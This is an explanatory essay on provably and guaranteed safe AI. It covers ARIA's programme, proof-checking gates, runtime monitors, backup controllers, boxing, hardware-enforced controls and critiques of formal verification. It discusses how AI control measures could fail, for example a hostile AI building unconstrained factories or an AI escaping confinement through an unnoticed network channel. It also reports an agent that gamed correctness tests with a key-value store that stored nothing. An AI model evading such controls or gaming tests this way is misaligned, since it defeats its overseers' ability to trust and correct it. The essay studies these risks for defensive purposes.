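The work begins with the world model and the specification. AI systems help experts by extracting data from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, and by proposing equations that fit measurements. Each proposal is a small change to a shared set of files, as in a software project, and people review every one. Another AI system discusses risks and benefits with groups of stakeholders and turns the results into proposed numerical limits. ARIA funded six teams to study the social side of this process, including how to combine people's conflicting safety preferences and how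 to design AI that follows the law.

ARIA's example specification compares two runs of the world model under the same unknown conditions, one in which the AI is in control and one in which it does nothing. The probability that the AI's run harms someone who would have been unharmed in the other run must be below 10⁻⁴. If doing nothing would black out a city, this specification would allow the AI to harm anyone the blackout would have harmed. A grid operator would need a better baseline, such as the controller already in use.

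Next, a training process produces a controller for the task. Training resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but the controller must also be easy to verify. When the verifier finds conditions in which the controller breaks the specification, the training process can use those conditions as new examples. A separate AI system searches for a proof certificate. The certificate has to show that

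for every C in I, P(the system behaves unsafely, starting from C) ≤ p%,

where C is one description of the starting conditions and I is the family of all the descriptions that the experts consider plausible. An ordinary evaluation covers a finite list of questions, while I can be infinite.

A small, formally verified checker then accepts or rejects the certificate. After a rejection, the checker returns an error message or a counterexample, and the AI systems try again. If the checker accepts the certificate, the controller can be used.

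ARIA set a limit of roughly human ability on the AI systems that write models and talk to people, but allowed the systems that search for proofs and controllers to be strongly superhuman. This division makes sense because a very capable AI might mislead a human reviewer about a world model, but a sound checker rejects invalid proofs however capable the AI that produced them.

### Handing over to a backup

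A certificate that covers every situation in advance may take too much computation. ARIA therefore considered putting a fast verifier inside the deployed system, together with a simple backup controller that only brings the system to a safe state. Before each action, the verifier must establish that the backup could very probably still do this after the action. If the verifier can't establish this in time, the backup takes over.

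Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead, and the backup can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. The main controller proposes to hold the car's speed for one second. That would leave 30 metres, which is enough for the backup, so the verifier accepts. The controller then proposes another second, which would leave only 10 metres. The verifier rejects this, so the backup brakes immediately and stops the car 5 metres short of the lorry.

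Safety over a whole journey follows by induction, because the car starts in a state from which the backup can recover and each accepted action leads to another such state. But if each certificate allows a small chance that recovery fails, these chances can add up. If the limit is one in a million per action, the total risk over 1,000 actions can be up to one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. Each proof is also easier because it covers less time.

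The backup's proof can fail too. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 metres per second squared, it needs about 33 metres to stop and hits the lorry, even though the verifier worked correctly. A runtime monitor is meant to catch this earlier by comparing sensor readings with the world model's predictions. If the car slows less than expected at the previous junction, the monitor can hand control to the backup while there is still plenty of room to stop. The backup should rely on weaker assumptions than the main controller, such as a much lower maximum braking rate, or the same error could make both fail.

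### Autonomous driving as an example

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch how the components would fit together in a driverless car. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ordered by priority. Avoiding a collision could rank above staying in lane, for instance, so the car may cross a line to avoid a cyclist. The rules can take different mathematical forms, including limits on probabilities and statements about the order of events.

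The world model is a set of driving scenarios. It describes the car's own components, nearby road users and how they behave, the shape of the road, the weather, the time of day, and people's preferences. Experts would write some parts, and a computer would learn others from data. The paper suggests Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for describing scenes, as one way to express the model.

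The car's AI system combines ordinary software and hardware with neural networks for perception, prediction, planning and control. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the specification can apply to the car as a whole, which matters because nobody has a formal definition of recognising a pedestrian correctly against which to verify the perception network. Engineers can instead define a collision in terms of positions and speeds. The difficulty is then in building the world model, which must include how often the perception network misses pedestrians.

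Monitors check whether the car is still in the conditions its designers approved it for. Switching the controller off on a motorway would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state. The backup has its own, smaller specification and a world model with weaker assumptions, and there may be several levels of backup.

The example shows what each part would contain, but it does not specify a particular verifier or an acceptable failure rate. It is a design for a guaranteed safe car, and the paper does not claim that anyone has built one.

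### The original programme and its intended demonstrations

ARIA put £59 million into its programme and split the work into three technical areas, each meant to refute a common reason for scepticism.

The first area, called scaffolding, responded to the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Its teams would develop a mathematical language for models and specifications, software to store them and check certificates, and an interface for experts who are not mathematicians. ARIA wanted models from different fields to fit together, so that an epidemic model could show how a lockdown changes demand for electricity. In the first funding call, for the underlying theory, ARIA offered up to £3.5 million in the first year and expected to fund 10 to 16 awards.

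The second area was machine learning. Sceptics doubted that an AI system with a proof could compete with one without a proof. ARIA planned to show in simulation that a trained controller with verified limits on risk could outperform uncertified ones and recover better from adverse events. A single British institution with strong security would do the work. ARIA worried that the results could make misuse easier. The worry is reasonable, because a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for a malicious specification.

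The third area, applications, addressed the objection that businesses would use mainstream AI anyway. Two to four teams would apply the tools in particular industries, aiming to get at least one organisation to use a system in its operations. ARIA (2025) later abandoned the selection of a machine-learning team and widened the first area to include software and hardware verification.

ARIA wanted a demonstration by the end of the original programme, in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. The AI would have to perform better than existing operations and be more robust. Candidates included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and allocating mobile-phone signals.

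ARIA looked for fields where scientists already understood the main processes, small measurement errors did not make predictions unreliable, and an existing controller could serve as a comparison. The difficulty was supposed to come mainly from the number of interacting parts. These criteria are sensible for a first attempt, but they exclude many of the settings where general-purpose AI worries people most. Success on the electricity grid would be weak evidence that anyone could model an AI that negotiates with people or does original biology.

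### Is this just confinement?

AI researchers have long discussed "boxing", or confining a powerful AI so it can affect the world only through a few narrow channels. A familiar worry is that even an AI that can only answer questions might persuade someone to let it out. A gatekeeper also stands between the AI and the world, so it may seem to have the same weakness.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that boxing restricts the kind of channel an AI can use, while their gate checks what passes through the channel. The difference matters because a person who reads an AI's plan may find it convincing for bad reasons, but a proof checker has no feelings or ambitions to exploit. The gate also allows an AI to do useful, complicated work, such as running a power station, that a very restrictive box would prevent.

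The reply doesn't remove the need for confinement, however. Verifying outputs does little good if the AI can send unverified ones over a network connection that nobody noticed. Engineers still have to ensure that every action goes through the gate, and the framework doesn't specify how. The paper does propose fairly strict confinement for one component, a proof-finding AI. It would be trained only on mathematics and computer science and could interact only with a theorem prover, so that it learns little about the outside world.

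The gate can also let through a harmful action if the world model omits the harm. Suppose an AI proposes a chemical process, and the model covers explosions but not slow contamination of groundwater. A checker could correctly accept a proof that the process meets its specification, even if it would contaminate groundwater. The AI systems that help people write the model could also still sway them, which is why ARIA's limit on those systems' ability is important.

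### Who would pay for it?

A company that spends heavily on safety may lose to one that doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that the costs of guaranteed safe AI can be spread over many systems. Unlike a round of testing, a good specification and verification method can be reused. Suppose a model, specification and verifier for one industry cost £50 million, and checking each new system then costs £1 million. If comparable testing costs £6 million per system, the two approaches cost the same after ten systems, and verification is cheaper from then on.

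This answer is plausible for an industry whose equipment changes slowly and whose firms share a world model. It is less convincing where the world model needs constant revision, or where each new AI is larger and harder to verify than the last. Proofs about even fairly simple software remain expensive, and a company that cannot afford the first system won't benefit from savings on later ones. Dalrymple and colleagues claim only that each further system would probably cost much less.

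ARIA also considered whether competing developers would accept the loss of performance. Its thesis models this as a simple game in which two developers each choose safe or mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0 to both, and winning the race with mainstream AI is worth 1 if there is no accident. In ARIA's main example, safe AI delivers about 17% of the economic value of unrestricted AI for ten years, after which the restriction ends. The expected values for one developer are as follows.

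| Developer's choice | The rival chooses safe AI | The rival chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safe AI | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Mainstream AI | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If a developer expects its rival to choose safe AI, it does better to choose safe AI too, because it gets 0.66 instead of the 0.51 it would get by racing. If it expects its rival to race, it does better to race. ARIA hoped a successful programme would persuade developers that the safe route was short and profitable enough for them to agree on it.

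The result depends on ARIA's assumption that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of causing an accident, compared with 0.6% for safe AI. If the mainstream risk is below about 34% and ARIA's other figures stay the same, a developer does better to race even against a safe rival. Many developers presumably believe their own risk is lower than that, so they would need another reason to choose safe AI, such as a legal requirement or customers who insist on a guarantee.

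## Provably safe systems: proofs for software and the hardware it runs on

A legal requirement to use safe AI works only if people obey it, so Tegmark and Omohundro want proof-checking chips to enforce it automatically. They compare this to drug approval, in which a company must satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug. Society would agree on the standards for AI in a similar way.

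Tegmark and Omohundro's main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory make it, and releases it from drones. They want a check at every stage. The design program would produce only molecules that are provably safe for humans, the data centre would run only certified programs, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones would each need a proof of safety before operating. These demands differ enormously in difficulty. A chip can check a program's certificate with existing mathematics, but nobody knows how to prove that a new molecule is harmless.

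### Why they rely on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro assume an adversary that is more capable than any person. It could persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard a system, and it could fake evidence that the system is safe. In his December 2023 talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argued that trying to prevent harm is not enough against such an adversary. He wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics.

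Suppose a drone's software responds to each altitude request by commanding the requested altitude or 120 metres, whichever is lower. The smaller of any number and 120 is at most 120, so no AI, however good at finding flaws, can make a request that produces a command above 120 metres. As with the lift, the proof covers the command but not the machine's movement, which is why Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs about hardware too.

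Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so a proof checker can be a small program that only has to read the proof once.

Finding a proof is a search problem. If each step offered just two options, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible 100-step proofs. A computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. If someone suggested the right halfway point, the computer could look for two 50-step proofs instead, which would take about 26 days. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to be good at suggesting such intermediate goals, and a bad suggestion only wastes time.

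### Building a compliant machine from its parts

A provably compliant system is hardware, software, social rules or a mixture of these that provably meets a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro propose controlling physical actions through "provable contracts", in which secure hardware allows an action only after checking that it obeys a formal rule. The idea extends blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that carry out transactions when agreed conditions hold. A "meta-contract" would govern changes to the rules, for instance by specifying who votes on them.

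For example, a chip might be permitted to run only certified programs, only in one data centre, and only until the end of the year. Engineers could divide the proof among the chip's parts roughly as follows.

| Part | What its proof would establish | What the proof would assume |
|---|---|---|
| Position sensors | The reported position is close to the true one | An attacker can deceive at most one of the three sensors |
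| Clock | The reported date is correct | The clock never loses power |
| Key memory | Only the checker can read the secret key | Activity in nearby cells does not disturb the memory |
| Tamper sensors | The chip erases its key before an intruder reaches it | The intruder uses a method that the engineers modelled |
| Checker | It accepts only valid proofs | Its circuits work as designed |
| Processor | It runs only what the checker accepts, at a permitted place and time | No other route leads to the processor |

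The proof for the whole chip can use each of these results without proving it again, and a proof for the data centre can then treat the chip as a single part. This makes large proofs manageable, but the assumptions accumulate, and if one entry in the right-hand column is false, the guarantee for the whole chip could fail.

In an attack called Rowhammer, for example, a program reads certain memory cells over and over until electrical interference changes bits in neighbouring cells that it never touched. A proof that treats memory as perfect ones and zeros misses this. Omohundro himself gave the example in a LessWrong forum discussion of Andrew Dickson's critical essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He thinks the remedy is to model the electronics formally and have AI rewrite programs so that they provably never trigger the fault.

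Tamper detection is meant to protect the parts from physical attack. A device might monitor temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and erase its cryptographic keys if it detects something abnormal. Laboratories might need a physical equivalent that destroys dangerous material. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an attacker who cannot steal a key could still disable the machine by triggering the key's erasure. Commercial chips already have secure areas for storing keys, but the paper's list of unsolved challenge problems includes proving that a device will detect every physically possible attack and developing a general framework for provably compliant hardware.

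### Limited chips and DNA synthesisers

Secure position sensors could let a chip work only within a permitted area, and a secure clock could let it run a program only until an expiry date. A regulator could also issue cryptographic tokens that the chip needs to keep working. If each token lasted an hour, every chip that depended on them would stop within an hour of the regulator issuing the last one. The regulator could halt a dangerous AI this way without understanding how it works. The key used to issue the tokens would be an obvious target, because a thief could use it to keep forbidden systems running.

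For DNA synthesisers, the difficulty depends on what has to be proved. The 2023 paper's "proof of safety" could mean a proof that a sequence is harmless. The 2024 guaranteed safe AI paper gives a narrower example, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could compare each order with a list, although someone would have to decide how close a match must be to count. If only exact matches counted, a customer could order a listed virus with one letter of its sequence changed.

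In the LessWrong discussion, Omohundro suggested a simpler rule. The machine would make a sequence only if a governing body had cryptographically signed it as safe. The proof would then involve signatures and no biology. If the governing body signed a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it without violating its specification.

### Russell's two-way check

In Russell's secure digital ecosystem, hardware runs only certified software, and that software runs only on hardware that checks for certification. If only the hardware checked, people could still run useful certified programs on old machines that also accept uncertified ones. If the software checked too, owners of old machines would lose access to those programs and so have a reason to replace their machines.

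The second check is difficult because an emulator can imitate a chip and pass it. Developers could encrypt the program so that only a key inside a genuine chip unlocks it. But anyone who obtained an unencrypted copy could delete the check, and neither proposal can recall software that people already have. Omohundro pointed out in 2024 that the openly available language model Llama 3.1 8B could already run on a $90 Raspberry Pi computer.

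### Replacing neural networks with code

Tegmark and Omohundro think neural networks succeed because they are easy to train. Calculus gives a way to adjust each number in a network to reduce its errors, but there is no such guide for searching through all possible Python programs. Once trained, a network is just one way of carrying out a computation, so they expect ordinary code to be able to replace the network without loss of performance. People would write the specification with AI's help, and AI would produce the code and a proof that it meets the specification.

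They see two ways to get the code. A language model could write it directly, or one AI could work out the algorithm inside another's trained network. The second approach would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal numbers produce its behaviour.

In *Opening the AI black box* (2024), Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues tried this on small problems. Their method, MIPS, trains recurrent neural networks, which read a list one item at a time and store what they need in a short row of numbers. MIPS searches for the smallest network that solves the task perfectly, simplifies it, and then looks for patterns in the stored numbers. Suppose one stored number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so each value can be written as 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and the network is in effect storing the whole number k. MIPS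 then tabulates how each input changes k, searches for a simple formula that fits the table, and writes the result as a Python program.

When the task was to add two binary numbers, the stored values formed four clusters. MIPS represented these as two bits, one for the current digit of the sum and one for the carry. Its program used the familiar method of adding column by column. The researchers then used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the program adds any binary numbers correctly, including numbers outside the test set. They had to do this step by hand.

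MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 by writing code from examples. MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo missed, and GPT-4 Turbo solved 11 that MIPS missed. The scores don't show which method is better, because Michaud and colleagues had chosen tasks that suited their networks and discarded those the networks could not learn. They present the methods as complementary.

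The networks were also tiny. Sixteen of the tasks needed only one stored number, and the most demanding needed 81. MIPS failed when noise put a few wrong entries in its table. It also failed when a network stored information as continuous quantities, as one did to find the most common number in a list. The second failure is more worrying for the larger plan, because networks that recognise faces or translate text probably depend heavily on continuous quantities.

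Extracting the algorithm would not supply a specification either. A good translation has no precise definition, unlike addition, so engineers could not prove that an extracted translation program translates correctly, though they could perhaps prove that it never opens a network connection. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports verified tools but argues that they are no substitute for work on AI safety and would be uncompetitive if offered in place of generally capable AI.

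By late 2025, Tegmark was promoting the more direct route. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) presented "vericoding", in which neural networks write formally verified code and people deploy that code instead of the networks. Success rates varied widely between programming languages. His team was applying the approach to the messaging app Signal. He also conjectured that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted.

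That would be convenient if true, but the 2023 paper raises a reason to doubt it. Humans are the only species that can turn their own skills into explicit instructions fairly well, so an AI might need roughly human-level general intelligence to do the same. Using language models might then work only after people had built the kind of system the method was supposed to make safe. Tegmark and Omohundro suggested having another AI study the network partly to avoid this problem.

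### Dickson's critique and the replies

Dickson argues that mathematicians prove things about symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. His examples include the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out failures caused by bugs in the landing software, but their proof did not cover a short circuit or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

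Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday conditions, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity. Another commenter objected that nobody can derive the behaviour of ordinary materials from that theory without approximations, many of which come from experiments. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. For machines on Earth, the approximations seem the more pressing problem.

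Omohundro argued more persuasively that a proof need not simulate every detail. For example, a weight of mass m on an ideal spring of stiffness k, moving at speed v at a distance x from its resting point, has total energy E = ½mv² + ½kx², which never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the weight keeps moving. Engineers can choose designs for which a simple argument like this works, so they don't need a method that can verify every possible machine. But real springs lose energy and sometimes break, and one commenter doubted that anyone would find such shortcuts for complex neural networks.

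Omohundro also pointed to the world's five million bridges, which rarely fail, because engineers follow tested rules. AI could design new bridges and prove that they follow those rules. A critic replied that the rules assume an honest engineer, and that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could find a design that obeyed them all. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful AI. He proposed proving safety against every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. Such a proof would give a much stronger guarantee, but someone would have to specify what those adversaries can do, including methods that no human has thought of.

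Biological harm is even harder to formalise. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do is to simulate it in a whole human body over years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. One commenter objected that nobody needs to make such a prediction, because the 2024 paper asks only for synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens. The commenter is right about the 2024 paper, but the 2023 paper did ask for designs that are "provably safe for humans", and Dickson's argument shows that this demand can't yet be met. Omohundro himself accepts that AI can't yet determine whether a DNA sequence is harmful.

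The same difficulty arises even when everything is software. Proving that a program is secure is much easier than proving that it is no threat to anything else. A commenter in the discussion thought it realistic to prove that a program will never run two motors in opposite directions, or that it resists a large range of attacks. But a harmless-looking series of requests could trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. To prove that a program will never send such a series, its author would need a description of every system it might contact, including the bugs.

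Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a machine matches the one described in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. He concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive and continuous inspection. Tegmark and Omohundro propose tracking parts from manufacture onwards with hardware that is itself provably secure. This could reduce the number of inspections, but somebody would have to inspect the first trusted machines.

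Another dispute concerns the probability of failure. Dickson took the proponents to be promising that it would be zero, but a commenter pointed out that guaranteed safe AI allows an upper limit above zero. Dickson replied that even a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon would be of little interest when people are trying to misuse the machine. He is right about 1%, since an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit of one in a billion would be very useful, but engineers could justify it only with an extremely accurate model of the machine and its attackers.

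The strongest examples have rules that mention only things a machine can check. They include a computer that admits nobody without valid credentials, a synthesiser that requires a signature, and a chip that stops without fresh tokens. An expiry date is nearly as good if the clock is secure. Limits on location are weaker, because position sensors usually depend on outside signals that an attacker might fake. All of these would be valuable and none requires a definition of harm, but they still depend on physical assumptions such as those in the table above.

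### Is it the only path?

The paper's full title is *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (artificial general intelligence). Tegmark and Omohundro defend the word "only" with Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that if a set of axioms does not prove a statement, some possible situation satisfies all the axioms and makes the statement false. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may well find.

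For a fully described computer with finite memory, if no proof of a safety property exists, the property does not hold. This is because the property either holds in every state the computer can reach, in which case a complete check of those states is a proof, or fails in at least one of them. But even a small memory has far too many possible states to check one by one, and the shortest proof might be too long for anyone to write down. So failing to find a proof doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

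The inference is weaker for physical machines because their axioms are incomplete. If the axioms don't specify how strong a lock is, they allow for the lock breaking, even if the real lock would hold. So a system can be safe even when engineers can't prove it from the axioms they have. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that infrastructure could be safe without anyone writing down the proof, but object that people would then have to make decisions without a guarantee. This supports the modest claim that only proof gives a guarantee, which is close to true by definition if a guarantee means certainty.

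They also claim that their approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, but the theorem can't establish that. People might avoid disaster by not building the most dangerous systems. In the 2024 discussion, Omohundro ranked several options by safety. The safest was never creating AI, followed by a long pause and then by confining powerful AI to a few regulated government laboratories. He rejected these options because he thought it was too late for them, a political judgement that others may reasonably dispute.

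Proof might not be enough, either. A commenter suggested that a hostile AI could secretly build its own factories and computers, free from the constraints of compliant hardware. Omohundro called this problem "potentially huge". His designs for a safe world require every AI to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he expects the greatest danger to come before that infrastructure exists.

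## What each design has to prove

A small invented example shows how much each proposal would have to prove about the same machine. An AI system decides how much power to draw from a battery that supplies a building, and the battery's temperature must stay at or below 60 °C. The world model is a single equation for the temperature one step later:

next T = 0.9T + 2.5 + 4u + w

T is the current temperature and u is the power drawn, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). The last term, w, is a disturbance such as hot weather, which the engineers assume never exceeds 1. If the AI draws no power and there is no disturbance, the battery settles at 25 °C. At constant full power it would settle at 65 °C, so something has to restrain the AI.

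The engineers install a gate that assumes the worst disturbance and allows a proposed u only if

0.9T + 3.5 + 4u ≤ 60.

At 50 °C the gate allows full power. At 60 °C it allows u up to 0.625, because 54 + 3.5 + 2.5 = 60. It always allows u = 0, because that gives at most 57.5 °C at the next step, so the AI always has a permitted action. The battery starts at or below 60 °C, and every permitted action keeps it there for one more step, so by induction it stays there for as long as the gate operates.

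Suppose a blocked vent can push w to 4. At 60 °C, with u at 0.625, the next temperature can be 54 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 4 = 63 °C. The proof is still valid, because it covers only disturbances up to 1. At 63 °C the gate rejects even u = 0, so the engineers would need a separate rule for a case their theorem doesn't cover. If the vent stays blocked, the battery keeps warming towards 65 °C even with the power off. With an accurate model, the engineers would have discovered this in advance. No controller can keep the battery below 60 °C against a constant disturbance of 4, so their attempt to find a proof would have failed and they would have had to improve the cooling.

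*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of error a model gap, a difference between the modelled environment and the real one. A requirement gap is a difference between the written requirements and what people want. In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent had to speed up a key-value store, which is software that saves values and returns them on request. The agent made it six times faster and passed every correctness test, but its program stored nothing and just regenerated the test values, which were predictable. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, and real values are not predictable. A proof based on the same requirements and model would not have helped.

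### Guaranteed safe AI and the permitted actions

For guaranteed safe AI, the induction above is nearly the whole proof. It concerns the actions that the gate permits, so the system that proposes u can be a neural network, a random number generator or a hostile program, and a developer can replace that system without changing the proof.

Engineers already build controllers like this. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a design for physical systems with random disturbances. A supervisor accepts an unverified controller's input only if that input follows a safety rule. Otherwise, it uses an input from a separate "safety advisor", which is designed to maximise the probability of staying safe. This design guarantees safety with a certain probability, whereas the battery's gate guarantees an absolute limit within its model.

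The battery theorem does not cover usefulness, so an AI that never draws any power satisfies the specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a similar example from software. GPT-4 wrote a formal specification for a program that finds the items two lists have in common. The specification required that every item in the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated test found the mistake, and the corrected version also requires every shared item to appear in the result.

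The battery's engineers could similarly require the system to supply at least 0.6 whenever the building requests it, which is within the gate's limit at every temperature up to 60 °C. A gate that only blocks actions can't enforce this, because it would also have to substitute 0.6 whenever the AI proposes less. Each further requirement like this moves more of the controller's work from the opaque AI into the part that needs a proof.

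### Well-founded AI and the agent's reasons

A well-founded agent would need proofs about how it updates its beliefs, how it plans and what it aims for. Suppose it starts with a 0.02 probability that the battery's fan has failed. The battery then gets 3 °C hotter than the agent predicted, which happens 90% of the time when the fan has failed and 1% of the time when it works. The agent's posterior, its updated probability that the fan has failed, should be 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.0098), or about 0.65.

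The proof about belief updating has to show that the agent's inference algorithm returns a value close to 0.65. The proof about planning has to show that the agent then picks the best action, or nearly the best, given those probabilities. If the probability of a failed fan can be wrong by 0.1, and outcomes are worth between 0 and 100, the agent may choose an action worth up to 20 less than the best one. If the planner can also fall short by 5, the two errors can add up to a loss of 25.

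The objective is the hardest part to prove correct. Engineers can prove that the agent maximises a certain quantity, but not that this quantity represents what the owner wants. Even Russell's theorem about assistance games holds only if the agent's starting probabilities meet certain conditions. He told Schmidt Sciences that he wants people to retain "absolute confidence" that AI systems will keep acting in their best interests, which is much more than a conditional theorem can support.

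One of the two main benefits of these extra proofs is that people can find out why the agent acts. Suppose it cuts the power at 52 °C, when the gate would have allowed maximum power. An engineer can look up the agent's reasoning, see that it gave a 0.65 probability to a failed fan, and send someone to check. If an opaque AI did the same, she would see only that the power had dropped.

The other benefit is some assurance about things nobody put into a specification. Suppose the building's fire alarm runs on the battery. An opaque AI that earns money by selling electricity could drain the battery overnight without breaking the temperature limit. A well-founded agent that is unsure how much the owner values the alarm has a reason to ask her first, as in the off-switch example. But this works only if the agent's model includes the alarm and its starting probabilities allow that she might care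 about it.

The agent's own world model can also be wrong. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) argues that if the model is a verified program, an agent can plan with exactly the rules that govern its environment. Any remaining error is then in the specification or in perception. This holds when the environment is itself symbolic, such as a game. But the engineers' equation only approximates a real battery, so a well-founded agent would be as exposed to the blocked vent as the gate is.

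The well-founded agent may give a weaker guarantee on temperature alone, because an agent that maximises expected value could accept a small chance of 61 °C in return for more power. An owner who wants a hard limit would have to build it into the agent or put a gate in front of the agent.

### Provably safe systems and the installed machine

So far the gate is only an inequality on paper. For a provably safe system, engineers also have to prove that the installed machine enforces that inequality, so the proof has to cover the code, the sensor and the chip.

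The code has to replace exact arithmetic with computer arithmetic, which rounds its results. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes VeriPhy, a tool that handles this step. It starts from a physical model that engineers have proved safe and generates machine code that checks and corrects every action of a separate, unverified controller. A chain of proofs connects the model to the machine code. The code also raises a flag if the physical system departs from the model in a way that might be unsafe. In the battery, such a flag might reveal the blocked vent.

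If the sensor can be wrong by up to 0.5 °C, the gate has to treat the battery as 0.5 °C hotter than the reading. At a reading of 60 °C, this lowers the highest permitted power from 0.625 to about 0.51. A more accurate sensor would allow more power, but someone would have to prove that it is more accurate and that nobody can falsify its readings by cooling the probe.

The chip needs proofs like those for the data-centre chip described earlier, with a similar limit on physical attacks. Engineers would also have to rule out any other route to the power switch. For example, a maintenance port that let a technician set u directly would make the theorem about the gate irrelevant.

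### The obligations side by side

The table below gives the core theorem for each design. The designs overlap, since Russell also asks for verified software and certified hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues regard verified hardware as a complement to their approach. The trusted base is everything a guarantee relies on that nobody has proved. It includes the theorem's premises, which the table lists separately.

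| | Well-founded AI | Guaranteed safe AI | Provably safe systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object proved | The agent's beliefs and choices follow from its model, data and objective, within known errors | Every permitted action keeps the modelled battery at or below 60 °C | The installed machine permits only those actions |
| Premises | The agent's model of the battery, and its starting probabilities, including those about the owner's preferences | The temperature equation, and w at most 1 | The same, plus a sensor error of at most 0.5 °C and a limit on physical attacks |
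| Rest of the trusted base | The proof checker, and any software or hardware without its own proof | The proof checker, and the code, sensor and chip that carry out the gate's rule | The proof checker, and the tools that inspect the finished parts |
| What forces a new proof | A new inference method, planner or model | A new battery, a wider range of disturbances or a different limit | Any change that affects the gate's rule, or a new part that doesn't meet the old part's specification |
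| What remains unproved | That the objective is what the owner wants, and that the model fits the battery | That the model fits the battery, and that 60 °C is the right limit | The same, and that the parts match their descriptions |

A design may need a new proof even if nobody changes it. Suppose the battery heats up more as it ages, so that the 4 in the equation becomes 5. At 60 °C the old gate still allows u = 0.625, which can now lead to 60.6 °C, so a new gate would have to limit u to 0.5. Krentsel and colleagues point out that models become outdated in this way, and recommend that developers record important assumptions, monitor them and track versions.

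When the requirements change, engineers also have to redo much of the verification, according to *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026). The same preprint describes how one person directed a group of AI agents for five weeks to produce a verified design, from the application down to a chip sent for manufacture. If others can reproduce this, the need for repeated proofs will be a much weaker objection to all three proposals, though people would still have to notice changes, such as an aging battery, that call for a new proof.

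### Is the world simpler than the policy?

The case for checking an AI against a world model depends partly on the claim that the world is easier to describe than good behaviour in it. The rules of chess, for example, are simpler than good play. Dalrymple and colleagues add that Euclid's axioms are much easier to write down than a program that is good at proving theorems from them.

The claim has some mathematical support, partly from Russell himself. In *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023) found a broad class of decision problems in which a fairly small circuit of fixed depth can represent the rules of the environment and the rewards. But a circuit of fixed depth has to be exponentially large to represent the optimal Q-function, which gives the value of each action in each state if the agent acts optimally afterwards.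 In their experiments in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the errors in approximating the rules and rewards were consistently smaller than those in approximating the Q-function.

A later paper, *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), found an even larger gap. Its examples are based on 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the player must set many switches on or off to satisfy a long list of conditions, each involving three switches. Checking a solution is easy, but nobody knows an efficient method that always finds one. Circuits of fixed depth and modest size can represent the rules of these problems, but representing the optimal policy is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as the puzzle itself. The gap may be even wider when the agent can't see the whole state, since the best action may then depend on everything it has observed so far.

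These theorems show that such problems exist, but they don't show that driving or medicine is one of them. They also concern optimal behaviour, and a simpler policy may be good enough. A simple policy makes the AI easier to understand, but proving the policy safe still takes a world model. For the battery, "never draw more than 0.6" is a safe policy and much simpler than the chemistry of a real battery, but an engineer needs some equation for the temperature to prove that it's safe.

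People can understand a well-founded agent, as Russell wants, even if its policy is too complex to write down, so the chess argument does not count against this design. The agent can contain a readable model and a general planning method, and work out each action when needed. For example, the rules of chess and a basic search procedure make a short program, and an engineer can understand why it chooses a move even if nobody could summarise how it plays. Zhu and colleagues' result arguably supports this kind of agent, since it suggests that learning a model can be easier than learning behaviour directly.

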